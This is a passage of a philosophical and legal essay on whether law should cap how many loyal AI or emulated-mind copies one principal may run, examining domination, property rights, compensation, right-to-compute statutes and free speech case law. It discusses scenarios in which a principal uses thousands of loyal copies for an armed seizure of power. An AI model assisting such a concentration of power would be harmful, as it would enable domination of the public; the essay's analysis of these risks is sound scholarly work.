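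Simpson gives the realistic example of a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of the Indian caste system, who draws water from a well shared with higher castes. Within living memory, people were lynched for this. Even if everyone in the village sincerely came to reject caste, the villagers could still attack him together, and only their convictions would stop them. The same is true of groups everywhere. A town of 10,000 people contains nearly fifty million possible pairs, and even more groups of three or more.

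Pettit cannot simply deny that unorganised groups have powers, because he relies on the people to resist a government that stops listening to them, which no citizen could do alone. Simpson compares the people to three officials who can launch a nuclear strike only by turning their keys at the same moment, so they have the power jointly but not individually. If citizens have such a joint power, they can also use it against any one of themselves, and if they lack it, the state dominates them all. Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on civic virtue, including other people's willingness to restrain themselves.

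Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has a power to act only if it meets certain conditions. They describe a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully if they acted together, and suppose that two of them would like to. They still cannot act together unless each knows what the other wants and they have a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out would be risky, because someone who suggested an attack to the wrong neighbour could end up isolated. Until the two overcome these obstacles, they do not have a power over the runner, though they might acquire one.

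Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in the early twentieth-century American South. The white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer to leave, the others will back the order. They dominate the Black customer even if nobody says a word. Citizens can be similarly ready to resist an unconstitutional government without being ready to attack a random neighbour, because the norms that unite them against the government would also lead them to oppose anyone who proposed the attack. Pettit compares them to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no joint plan to attack cyclists.

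The reply is convincing about strangers in a park but less so about the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have good reason to fear the masters, since two of them could easily form a plan. They say he fears the probability that the masters will come to dominate him, and that they do not dominate him yet. Here Lovett and Pettit rely on probability much as Carter and Kramer do, and it is hard to say how easy it must be to form a plan before the masters already have the power. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom might be possible but finds its requirement of protection too vague for a definite verdict.

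### What loyal copies change

Simpson, Lovett and Pettit are arguing about groups of people. Applied to loyal copies, their dispute comes out differently.

For 10,000 independent people to attack someone together, they would have to want to, learn that the others wanted to, and agree on a plan. A principal with 10,000 loyal copies can skip most of this. Once she wants the attack, the copies will help because they put her aims first. They don't have to find out whether the others are willing, and her orders can supply the plan. The copies are therefore an actual force under her will, while the independent people are only a possible coalition. Lovett and Pettit explain in their reply why we need not regard every crowd as a threat to our freedom, but the same reasoning counts against this principal.

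Her force is also more flexible than most human organisations. Lovett and Pettit count a corporation as an agent with a lasting will, but that will covers only the kinds of decisions the corporation is organised to make. People who joined an insurance company to sell policies would probably refuse to storm a building. Fully loyal copies would do whatever their principal wanted, as long as they had the skills and equipment.

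If Simpson is right, the non-domination case fails in its original form, because everyone is already under the power of countless possible groups and a cap could not free them. But his conclusion that our freedom depends on other people restraining themselves gives a different reason to worry about loyal copies. An attack by 10,000 humans requires thousands of people to abandon their restraint, whereas one person could launch an attack with 10,000 loyal copies. Simpson remarks in passing that machines might one day protect people without anyone deciding that they should. Loyal copies could not do that, because their protection would depend on their principal's decision.

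A cap of 100 would bring back some of the old obstacles. A hundred principals would have to find one another, reveal what they wanted and agree on a plan to assemble 10,000 copies, and any of them could report the rest. In Lovett and Pettit's terms, the cap would replace an actual power with one that the principals might acquire. The cap would not restore the situation before there were copies, since a hundred conspirators are much easier to recruit than 10,000. It would achieve little if one principal controlled the other ninety-nine, as in the proxy case. Nor would it help if even a few copies were so capable that nobody could control them, a problem that *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises about superintelligent AI.

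### Whether principals dominate their copies

A principal may dominate her own copies as well as the people outside her force. Pettit assumes that domination matters only when it affects natural persons, meaning individual human beings rather than organisations, so including digital minds extends his theory. The extension would not cover tools, which have no choices to interfere with. But if the copies are persons, their principal dominates them unless the law stops her from pausing, deceiving, retraining or deleting them whenever she likes. She could also restore a copy's mind to an earlier saved state, a power no slave owner had over a slave.

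Lovett and Pettit say that a person's protection has to hold even if her preferences were to change. This answers the objection that a loyal copy wants what its principal wants, so she never has to interfere with it. According to IEET's *Freedom*, a post on a technology ethics website, if we ignored such changes, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want only what the warden wanted. Someone else adapted the loyal copy's preferences, which hardly seems to make it freer than the prisoner.

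There is a difference, however. The prisoner once wanted other things and could want them again. If loyalty is so central to a copy that a version with other wishes would be a different mind, it is unclear what it means to ask how the principal would treat that copy if it disagreed with her. This may protect some principals from the charge, but probably not those who follow Shulman's suggestion of replacing copies before experience changes their values. They expect that a copy might come to disagree, and they have arranged to get rid of it first. (Whether it wrongs a copy to build loyalty into it is another matter.)

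It is harder to judge whether an emulated person who copies herself dominates her copy. Before the copying, she might agree that the copy will do her filing, and the copy will remember agreeing. This resembles the case of the drinker who gives away his key, except that he can always get it back by waiting a day. If the copy could end the arrangement on similar terms, the original would not dominate it by holding it to the agreement in the meantime. If the copy had no way out, the original would dominate it, whatever it remembered agreeing to. But if the copy and the original are the same person, she does not dominate it, because domination requires two people.

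A cap would do little for copies that already exist. Principals could still delete or retrain the copies they kept running, and the copies they had to stop would not become free. Whether a paused copy ever ran again would still depend partly on its principal's decisions, and a deleted copy would no longer exist to be free. Over time, fewer copies would live under a principal's power, but this counts in the cap's favour only if preventing a dominated life is an improvement.

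Copies would benefit more from laws that limit what principals may do to them. The law could forbid principals to delete or alter a copy at will, give each copy a right to leave, and let someone bring its case to court. Pettit compares such laws to antibodies, which make people immune even if they don't know they have them. On his theory, a right to leave could protect a copy that never wanted to use it. That right would protect the principal's neighbours much less, because a copy that never leaves can still carry out her orders.

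## The property objection

A principal with 10,000 loyal copies can object that a cap would interfere with her property. She bought the computers from a willing seller, paid a developer for the software and pays for her own electricity. Running one more copy takes nothing from anyone and hurts no one. With a cap of 100, the legislature would make her stop running 9,900 copies because of what she might do with them, although so far she has only used her own property on her own premises.

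It doesn't matter to this objection whether she needs so many copies or deserves them. What matters is how she acquired them.

### Acquiring copies by consent

In chapter 5 of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everybody in common. He answered that people own themselves and therefore their labour. Someone who gathers apples from a wild tree mixes labour with them and so comes to own them without needing anyone else's consent, at least where "enough, and as good" remains for others. Locke compared this to drinking from a river, which injures nobody when plenty of water is left.

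Software fits this picture even better than a river does, because copying it leaves every other copy intact. Chips and electricity fit less well, because if twenty principals bought most of the available chips, they might not leave enough, or as good, for other people. But that objection is about computing power, and it would apply equally to a weather forecaster who bought the same chips. Locke also thought that people could take only as much as they could use before it spoiled, but saved copies don't spoil, and neither of his limits leads to a number like 100.

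Most principals will buy what they need instead of taking it from nature, and Robert Nozick's theory covers purchases. In chapter 7 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asks readers to imagine that society has distributed wealth in whatever way they think fairest. A million basketball fans then each drop 25 cents into a box to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Nozick concludes that the new distribution is also just, because the fans were entitled to spend their money and people who stayed at home still have everything they had before. He adds that a government could preserve the original distribution only by constantly interfering with what people chose to do with their shares.

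The same argument applies to computing power. Suppose every adult in a country starts with enough to run one copy, and 9,999 of them rent their shares to a tax lawyer who wants a bigger practice. She can now run 10,000 copies. If the starting shares were fair and everyone agreed to the deal, it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen answered Nozick in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) by denying that a voluntary exchange leaves everyone else's position unchanged, because what people can do with their own share depends partly on how much other people hold. Fans might refuse to pay if they thought about the power Chamberlain would gain, and their children will have to live with the result without having had the chance to refuse. Cohen's reply is stronger against the tax lawyer than against Chamberlain, because Chamberlain would have to use his $250,000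 to persuade people to act for him, while the lawyer's copies will already do what she wants.

American law already restricts some voluntary purchases for a similar reason. The Clayton Act of 1914 forbids one company to buy another if the purchase may substantially reduce competition. But regulators can examine each merger separately, while a cap of 100 would stop even a principal whose additional copies gave her no power over anyone.

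Nozick himself accepted a limit on property rights. He thought that someone who owned the only waterhole in a desert could not charge whatever he liked, even if he had bought it fairly and the other waterholes had dried up later. But he did not think a seller could complain when a new rival took some of his customers. On this view, an accountant who lost her job to loyal copies would have no claim against their principal. People whom the copies left unable to defend themselves might have one, but Nozick did not discuss such a case.

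### Chomanski's argument against a ban

The artificial persons that Chomanski has in mind are servants whose strongest desire is to meet human needs. They could resist this desire only with great effort, and satisfying it makes them very happy. His first argument that building them should be legal, even if it is wrong, has three steps:

1. The only purpose of criminal law is to prevent harm to other people.
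2. Bringing these servants into existence harms neither the servants nor anyone else.
3. Therefore, bringing them into existence should not be a crime.

He supports the second step by citing the philosopher Steve Petersen's view that creating such servants does not harm them. He then argues that the conclusion would hold even if it did.

In one of Chomanski's analogies, a professor who wants a gifted student to continue his work persuades her to become a philosopher, without mentioning the other careers that would have suited her equally well. She trusts him completely and develops an overwhelming desire to follow his advice. This is manipulative, but most people would think that someone who locked the professor in a closet for it had gone too far. Chomanski reasons that criminal punishment would also be excessive, because it too is coercive and violent.

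In another analogy, a couple have a son only because they want help on their farm. They raise him to be obedient, though they would grudgingly let him leave. A neighbour who responded by locking the parents in her barn for a year would act wrongly, and Chomanski thinks this would still be true if the parents had used genetic engineering to make their son obedient.

A supporter of a cap might say that she wants to fine principals or take away their licences, not imprison them. Chomanski anticipates this reply, arguing that Clancy's response would still seem excessive if Clancy merely forbade the professor to advise students and locked him up only when he ignored the ban. But the same reasoning would count against parking rules, since a driver who ignores enough fines may also end up in jail, and few people conclude that towns should not have such rules.

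A more serious difficulty is that these relationships endanger nobody outside them. The professor might harm his student, and the parents might harm their son, but no one else is at risk. Chomanski also stipulates that the servants meet only morally unobjectionable needs, in unobjectionable ways. These assumptions are reasonable in a paper about whether servitude wrongs the servants, but defenders of a cap reject them because they think large numbers of loyal copies threaten other people.

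Suppose the couple in the farm example have 10,000 sons who will obey any order, and the barn is full of rifles. If the neighbours took the rifles away, it would no longer be obvious that they had gone too far, even if the couple had never threatened anyone. If there were no rifles and the sons only grew wheat, interfering would still seem wrong. The analogy therefore supports a limit on armed copies more than a limit on copies in general.

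Chomanski makes one exception to his argument, allowing that some prohibitions may be necessary for extremely servile minds, such as Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of a servant who would gladly die to spare its owner a 1% chance of death. But he doubts that a legislature could say exactly where extreme servility begins. If a law forbids servants who would die to prevent a 1% loss in their owner's welfare, it is unclear whether it should also forbid those who would die to prevent a 10% loss, or for a 15% chance of avoiding nuclear war. He suggests a deliberately vague law against a "grossly inadequate" lack of self-respect, which communities could interpret in their own ways.

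This exception might cover many loyal copies, including any that would accept deletion after an hour's work. But unlike a cap, it would forbid even one extremely servile copy while allowing 10,000 slightly less servile ones. If each community set its own threshold, a principal could run her copies on computers in a more permissive town.

### If copies are persons, or if they are things

Chomanski defends a freedom to build artificial persons, which is different from a right to own them. A principal who objects to the cap on property grounds has to say what kind of thing she owns.

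If her copies are persons, Locke's theory works against her. It starts from the claim that people own themselves and their labour, so each copy would own itself and whatever it produced. She could not consistently use this claim to defend her title to the computers but reject it for the copies. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution also forbids slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime.

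She might reply that she made the copies, or paid someone who did. Robert Filmer made a similar argument when he defended the absolute power of kings by comparing it to the power of fathers over the children they had begotten. Locke replied that fathers do not really make their children, because they do not know how to construct a living body, and that the real maker is God. That reply would not work against engineers who designed a digital mind in detail. But anyone who thinks that persons own themselves already has a reason to reject the principal's claim, however skilled the engineers were.

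She would still own the hardware, and perhaps she could refuse to let another person run on it, as a landlord can turn away a tenant. But owning the hardware would not make her the owner of that person's work, just as a landlord does not own the work of tenants.

If the copies are things, she can own them, but ownership does not include a right to use things however one likes. In his essay *Ownership* (1961), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed the standard features of full ownership in developed legal systems. They include the rights to possess, use, manage and receive income from a thing, but also a prohibition on harmful use. A car's owner, for example, may not drive it through her neighbour's gate. Similarly, owning 10,000 copies would not entitle anyone to threaten people with them.

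This answer weakens the property objection less than the answer about persons does. Honoré's rule forbids harmful uses, and a principal whose copies check invoices is not using them harmfully. A cap would forbid her to run the 101st copy whatever it did. To justify that, supporters of the cap need to show that copies are among the few things dangerous enough for the law to limit before anyone misuses them. For example, fire codes limit how much fuel people can store in a building, and US federal law has generally barred private citizens from acquiring newly made machine guns since 1986. An armed robot would easily qualify, but a copy that checks invoices would qualify only if its principal could quickly switch it to another purpose.

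Copies with interests that fall short of personhood would be more like animals, which people can own. Many towns limit how many dogs a household may keep, mostly because of noise, smell and neglect, and the limits apply even if the household's dogs have caused no harm. So a numerical limit is compatible with ownership. But a dog limit is a modest burden with an obvious local purpose, while a cap on copies could close a business.

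### Whether a contract would help

Locke counted both the grass his horse had eaten and "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own property, though he had only hired the servant. A principal could similarly concede that her copies are persons and say that they work for her under contract. This looks promising, because there is no general limit on how many people an employer may hire.

The copies' agreement might not count as consent. A copy might agree to work only because its developer designed it to want to. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, but they do not think consent is always enough protection. They worry about engineered consent and about an unusually compliant mind that copies itself to meet demand until the copies form "an enormous exploited underclass".

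A worker under contract must also be able to quit. Locke thought nobody could become a slave by agreement, though people could sell themselves into what he called drudgery, in which the master had no power to kill them. Mill thought the state should refuse to enforce slavery contracts. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that presumed fraud when workers took an advance on their wages and then left without repaying it. The Court held that a state could not use the threat of criminal punishment to keep people at work.

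Nozick, unlike Locke and Mill, thought that a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. But even this view would not give a principal ownership of a loyal copy, because it requires a seller who owned himself before the sale. A copy designed to be loyal from its first moment never had a chance to refuse. An emulated woman could perhaps sell herself, but if her copy is a different person, she cannot sell the copy. If they are the same person, she has nobody else to contract with.

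Suppose these problems have solutions, and all 10,000 copies have fair contracts and can leave whenever they like. The principal then has a better claim than an owner would, because it rests on the copies' freedom to work for her as well as on her own interests. But a contract does not settle what the parties may do to other people. To protect customers, the law forbids companies to fix prices even when they all consent. Similarly, if a loyal workforce endangers outsiders, its consent to work does not remove the danger.

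### Nozick's rule for risky activities

Nozick thought that the state may sometimes forbid a risk despite property rights. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he considers a society that lets people do dangerous things as long as they compensate their victims afterwards. He objects that some acts frighten everyone. If people knew that a stranger might break their arm and then pay for it, they would live in fear, and those who were never injured would not be compensated for that fear.

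But a society could not forbid every risk, because then hardly anyone could drive. As a compromise, Nozick proposes that people may forbid an activity that merely risks harming others if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. In his example, they may forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, even though he might never have had an accident. They would then have to pay any extra that taxis and similar expenses cost him beyond what he would have spent on a car.

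Someone might object that people either have a right to forbid the activity and owe nothing, or have no such right and should leave the driver alone. Nozick replies that they might have a right to forbid it only if they compensate the driver.

He limits the rule in two ways. It covers only activities that people generally engage in and that are important in their lives, so someone forbidden to play Russian roulette on strangers gets no compensation. It also compensates people only for being worse off than others normally are, not for everything they would have gained from the risky activity.

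The main difficulty for a cap is that a principal would have to choose to attack, whereas a driver doesn't choose to have a seizure. In chapter 6, Nozick tentatively suggests that nobody may forbid an act that would cause harm only if the agent later made a separate, major decision to do wrong. He makes an exception for acts that are a planned step towards the wrong. On this principle, a legislature that capped the twenty private principals would violate their rights even if it compensated them, because there is no evidence that any of them is planning an attack.

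Supporters of a cap could answer that this principle is reasonable only when other people can still intervene after the decision. The law can let people buy kitchen knives because most of them will never attack anyone and the police can deal with those who do. If a principal with 10,000 armed copies decided to seize the capital, nobody might be able to stop her. This answer is strong for copies that can fight or could soon learn to, but weak for copies that practise law, because the courts could still intervene after a principal decided to abuse them.

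### What compensation would involve

Full compensation could be expensive. Suppose each copy in the worked case earns its principal $5,000 a year after costs. A principal who had to stop 9,900 copies would lose $49.5 million a year, and the twenty private principals together would lose $990 million a year. The state agency would not have a comparable claim, because compensating it would only move public money from one account to another.

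Nozick's rule might require much less. If the cap applied to everyone, each principal could still run as many copies as anybody else, so it is unclear whether any would be worse off than normal. A legislature might owe something to a firm that had to hire human replacements to honour its existing contracts. It would owe more if it exempted one of the firm's competitors.

The principals would also keep their hardware. They could rent it to other people or, if the law allowed, use it to run their remaining copies faster. A principal who could get around the cap by getting the same work from 100 faster copies would lose very little and could claim very little compensation. The legislature would therefore face an awkward choice, because the more a cap reduced the principals' power, the more it would cost in compensation.

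Paying for each copy would also invite abuse. A principal who heard about the plan could quickly start thousands of copies and claim compensation for all of them. To prevent this, the legislature would have to base payments on the number of copies running on an earlier date, or on the lost value of the hardware.

Existing American law would probably give principals less than they wanted. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts often allow regulations that reduce its value without payment. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders had legally acquired objects containing eagle feathers. The Supreme Court held that Congress's ban on selling such objects was not a taking, partly because the traders could still keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. A principal who kept her computers and the saved states of her copies would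 be in a similar position.

If copies are persons, there is a stronger objection to paying their principals. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million for the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems themselves may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect the public. They say the case is especially strong when society can pay after the need for intense safety measures has passed. Keeping saved copies would make this possible. A legislature that followed this suggestion might set aside money to run the paused copies later, under laws that let them choose their own work.

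### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators have tried to give computer owners extra legal protection. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed that April, applies to government actions that restrict people's ability to own computing resources privately or use them for lawful purposes. If such an action infringes their fundamental rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act defines computing resources to include hardware, software and machine learning, so it would easily cover loyal copies.

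A cap in Montana would therefore face a demanding test. The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under the control of an AI system has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
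- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances caused by the physical infrastructure of data centres.

None of these resembles a cap, but the list is open-ended, and preventing an armed takeover would surely qualify. Preventing domination by someone who never harms anyone would be harder to fit the definition. A limit of 100 on every kind of copy would also be hard to justify as narrowly tailored, since the state could start by restricting only armed copies.

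The phrase "lawful purposes" is open to some argument. A court would probably ask whether the copy's work, such as checking invoices, was lawful in itself. A state lawyer might argue instead that once a cap makes the 101st copy illegal, nobody can run it for a lawful purpose, but that reading would exempt every restriction from the Act.

In other respects, the protection is limited. The Act binds state and local government but expressly does not override federal law, so Congress could impose a cap in Montana as easily as anywhere else. The state legislature could also amend or repeal the Act. It tried to give the right a firmer basis by finding that the state constitution's guarantees of property and expression already include it. An owner could make that argument in court, but the judges would decide for themselves what the constitution protects.

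ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from an American organisation that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, has very similar wording. Similar bills have made slow progress in other states. New Hampshire's would have based the right on privacy as well as property and expression, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) reports that it did not become law and is in "interim study". An Ohio committee approved an amended version in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by August. South Carolina's bill went to a House committee in January 2026. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that such laws would make it harder for states and cities to regulate AI, and that a similar measure in Idaho failed in committee.

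### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Other state laws bear on the principal's choice between ownership and contract. In 2022, Idaho prohibited granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah prohibited government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in several categories, including AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather.

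None of these laws limits how many copies someone may run or creates a right to own a digital mind. But they would make it very hard for a principal to rely on a contract with her copies, because a system without legal personhood normally cannot be a party to one. In those states she would have to claim the copies as property. It is less clear how the laws would apply to an emulated human, whom a court might regard as an artificial intelligence or as a human being running on a computer.

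A legislature can decide who may sign a contract or bring a lawsuit, but it cannot settle whether a copy is morally a person. American slave codes treated human beings as property, but those human beings were still persons. The practical effect of such a law on the principal depends on what else the state protects. In Idaho, she could treat her copies as property, but she would not have Montana's additional protection if the legislature limited how many she could run.

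## The free expression and association objection

The property objection applies to a principal's copies whatever work they do. A principal whose copies write, publish or campaign can add that a cap limits her freedom of speech. People who object on these grounds make three independent claims. The first is that making a copy is itself expression, like writing a book. The second is that copies carry their principal's speech to other people, so fewer copies means less speech. The third is that a principal and her willing copies form an association, whose membership the state has no right to limit.

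No court has ruled on a cap on loyal copies, so both sides argue from cases, mostly American, about computer code, chatbots, election spending, clubs and private armies. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech, and software developers have relied on it since the 1990s.

### Whether making a copy is expression

Programmers write software in languages that other programmers can read, and an engineer who designs a digital mind's character makes some of the same choices as a novelist. She might ask why the state may limit how many minds she runs if it may not limit how many novels she writes.

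American courts faced a simpler version of this question when the government required a licence to put encryption software on the internet. Programmers write software as source code, which trained people can read, and another program translates it into object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a professor wanted to publish the source code of an encryption method he had invented. A divided appeals court ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The majority added that much software is surely not expressive. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never did, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

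Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code without a licence, but might need one to export the chapter electronically. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He thought a court should consider the code's function only when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. He sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules were valid.

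The government did better in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that decrypted DVDs, and film studios sued under a law against distributing such tools. The judges agreed that code can be speech, but they distinguished what it tells a reader from what it makes a computer do. A cook has to read a recipe and decide to follow it, whereas a program can act at the click of a mouse. The judges compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would target what the keys can unlock even if a few had slogans engraved on them. They upheld the order to take the program down.

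In February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, went further. New Jersey forbids people to give unlicensed residents computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a company that publishes such files, argued that all code is protected speech. The judges replied that robbing a bank can teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a right to do it. They held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code, and that anyone who wants its protection must show that the regulated use communicates ideas. To assess this, they would consider who is communicating through the code, who or what receives the message, and for what purpose. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates needs any further sign of expressiveness. Edwards (2026) reports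 in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey in September to file a response, which does not mean it will take the case.

On this reasoning, a principal has a good claim to publish a digital mind's code but a poor claim to run it 10,000 times. A cap of 100 copies would leave her free to publish the code, study it and teach from it, and would only stop her from starting the 101st copy. The command that starts a copy is a message to a computer, and *Corley* treats such messages as outside the First Amendment altogether. An observer would also learn nothing new about the mind's design from the 101st copy, because it starts out identical to the first hundred.

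An artist might be an exception if she ran 10,000 copies of one mind in 10,000 simulated rooms to show how far they diverge, because the number of copies would be part of the work. She could probably satisfy the Third Circuit's test, but a firm whose copies check invoices could not. Her case therefore supports exempting a few works but gives little reason to reject the cap.

The claim is more troubling if the principal is an emulated person and her copies are further instances of her. Running a copy would then be a way of thinking, and limiting how much someone may think sounds worse than limiting how many servants she may have. Bostrom and Shulman accept that freedom of thought, like freedom of speech, would need adapting for minds with superhuman capabilities, partly because a powerful mind could create conscious beings within its own thoughts and abuse them. A cap would not limit how fast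 she thinks, so it restricts her less than it might seem to.

### Whether what a copy says is speech

Unlike the code cases, which are about the text of a program, chatbot cases are about what a program writes when it runs. The best-known began with the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida, whose mother blamed a chatbot made by Character Technologies and sued the company. The law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its chatbot to video game characters and asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused in May 2025. According to a Free Speech Center report, she said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech, but she also found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive that output.

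Her ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early one by a single trial judge. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free expression group FIRE, describes her analysis as cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got the answer wrong. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that what an AI system writes is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would let the government decide what AI systems may say. The parties have reportedly settled, so *Garcia* will not resolve the question.

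Other courts will have to decide how the First Amendment applies to liability for AI. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack in which her husband died, and she disputes OpenAI's free speech defence (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, October 2026).

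These developers have trouble showing that a chatbot's words are their own, because nobody at the company chose them. Several social media companies failed for a related reason in August 2026, when they tried to block a California law that restricts addictive feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*, the judge thought that a feed mirrors the user's interests and does not express the platform's views. A principal is in a better position than either kind of company because her copies put her aims first. What they publish for her is about as much hers as a speech her speechwriter drafted.

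If the copies are persons, they may also have views of their own to express, although a state that denies AI legal personhood would probably not let them claim a right to do so. People who enjoy reading what a principal's copies write could still have a claim. Judge Conway recognised a right to receive a chatbot's output without deciding that the chatbot or its maker was speaking, and these readers could ask for the same protection.

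This objection does not help a principal whose copies guard a warehouse. Even FIRE concedes that the First Amendment may apply differently to an AI system when it acts in the world than when it provides information.

### Whether the state may limit how much someone says

Suppose a principal wants to persuade the 500,000 voters in her district, and each copy can hold 20 conversations a day. With 10,000 copies, she could reach every voter in two and a half days, but with 100 copies it would take 250 days, and the election might be over by then. A cap would greatly reduce how often she could express her opinions, though it would not censor any of them.

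In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress could limit speech in this way. Congress had set a $1,000 limit both on what people could give to a candidate and on what they could spend independently to support one. The Court upheld the limit on contributions because a large gift may buy favours from the candidate, or appear to, and because a gift expresses only general support for the candidate, who turns the money into speech. It struck down the limit on independent spending because nearly every way of reaching a large audience costs money. It compared such a limit to telling people they may drive as far as they like on a single tank of petrol.

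The government had also argued that spending limits would give citizens a more equal influence over elections. The Court answered that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it held that corporations are also free to spend independently on elections.

A cap on the copies a principal uses for her own campaign would look much like the spending limit the Court struck down. Lending 5,000 of them to a candidate would look more like a contribution, which Congress can limit. Even then, the Court might object to an overall cap. In *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), it left in place the limits on what a donor could give to each candidate but struck down a limit on the donor's total giving to all candidates and committees.

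The distinction between spending and giving becomes less clear when the gift is labour. Federal election law does not count a volunteer's unpaid work as a contribution. If the copies are tools, lending them to a candidate is a gift with a market price. But if the law recognised the copies as individuals, a principal might supply a candidate with 10,000 full-time volunteers without reporting any contribution. The rule makes sense for humans because each volunteer has to decide to take part. Bostrom and Shulman give campaign finance laws as an example of institutions that assume people are bad at coordinating, and suggest such institutions may need revision.

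They also argue that free speech might need adapting for AI systems with superhuman abilities, noting that campaign finance laws may already restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. This comparison concerns the rights of the AI systems themselves, but it extends naturally to a person who speaks through thousands of copies. It is weaker than it seems in the United States, where, after *Buckley* and *Citizens United*, a billionaire may spend as much as he likes on his own political advertising.

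The comparison works better in Europe. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), a campaign group wanted to air a television advert showing a girl in chains in an animal's cage, followed by a chimpanzee in the same position. British law forbade paid political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights accepted, by nine votes to eight, that a state could use such a ban to stop wealthy groups from distorting public debate. The ban could cover this group, though it was neither rich nor dangerous, because the majority thought a general rule could be fairer than having officials judge each advertiser separately.

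Supporters of a cap could use that reasoning to defend a rule that also restricts harmless principals. But the majority relied heavily on the narrowness of the British ban, which still let the group advertise in newspapers, on posters and online. A limit on using copies to telephone voters might be upheld on the same reasoning, but a cap of 100 would be broader, applying to every medium and to copies that never discuss politics.

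*Buckley* also upheld rules that made campaigns disclose their donors. A similar rule could require every copy to tell people whom it works for. This would stop a principal from passing off her copies' 200,000 conversations a day as the opinions of 10,000 independent citizens, though she could still have those conversations.

### Whether loyal copies can associate

If 10,000 people joined a church or a political party, a law that made all but 100 of them leave would be outrageous. A principal whose copies are persons could argue that the copies have also joined together for a common cause, and that they are more committed to it than most party members are to theirs.

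The US Supreme Court explained what freedom of association protects in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984). The Jaycees were a national organisation for young men that refused to let women become full members. When two local chapters in Minnesota admitted women anyway, the organisation threatened to expel the chapters, and the state ruled that its policy was unlawful discrimination. The Court distinguished intimate association, such as marriage and family life, from expressive association, in which people join together to speak, worship or campaign. The chapters were clearly not intimate associations, because they had hundreds of members and almost no selection. They had some claim to protection as an expressive association, but the Court upheld the state's decision because Minnesota had a compelling reason to end discrimination, was not trying to suppress any idea, and had chosen the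 least restrictive way of doing so.

A force of 10,000 copies would not be an intimate association either. It could be an expressive one if the copies campaigned, but not if they ran a tax practice. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result in *Roberts*, wrote separately that the Constitution gives very little protection to associations whose main business is commerce.

It is harder to say whether copies that cannot dissent associate at all. The Court observed in *Roberts* that freedom to associate presupposes a freedom not to associate. A fully loyal copy never decided to join its principal and would never decide to leave. Monks in a monastery associate even if they agree about everything important, but a monk can lose his faith and leave, so the monastery has to keep persuading him to stay. Someone born into a religion did not choose it either, but may later reject it.

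Freedom of association also helps people with unpopular opinions find one another and be heard. When 10,000 people march, onlookers learn that 10,000 people were willing to come, but if the marchers are one principal's loyal copies, onlookers learn only what the principal thinks, which she could have told them herself. If the copies and the principal are all the same person, freedom of association does not apply, because association takes at least two people.

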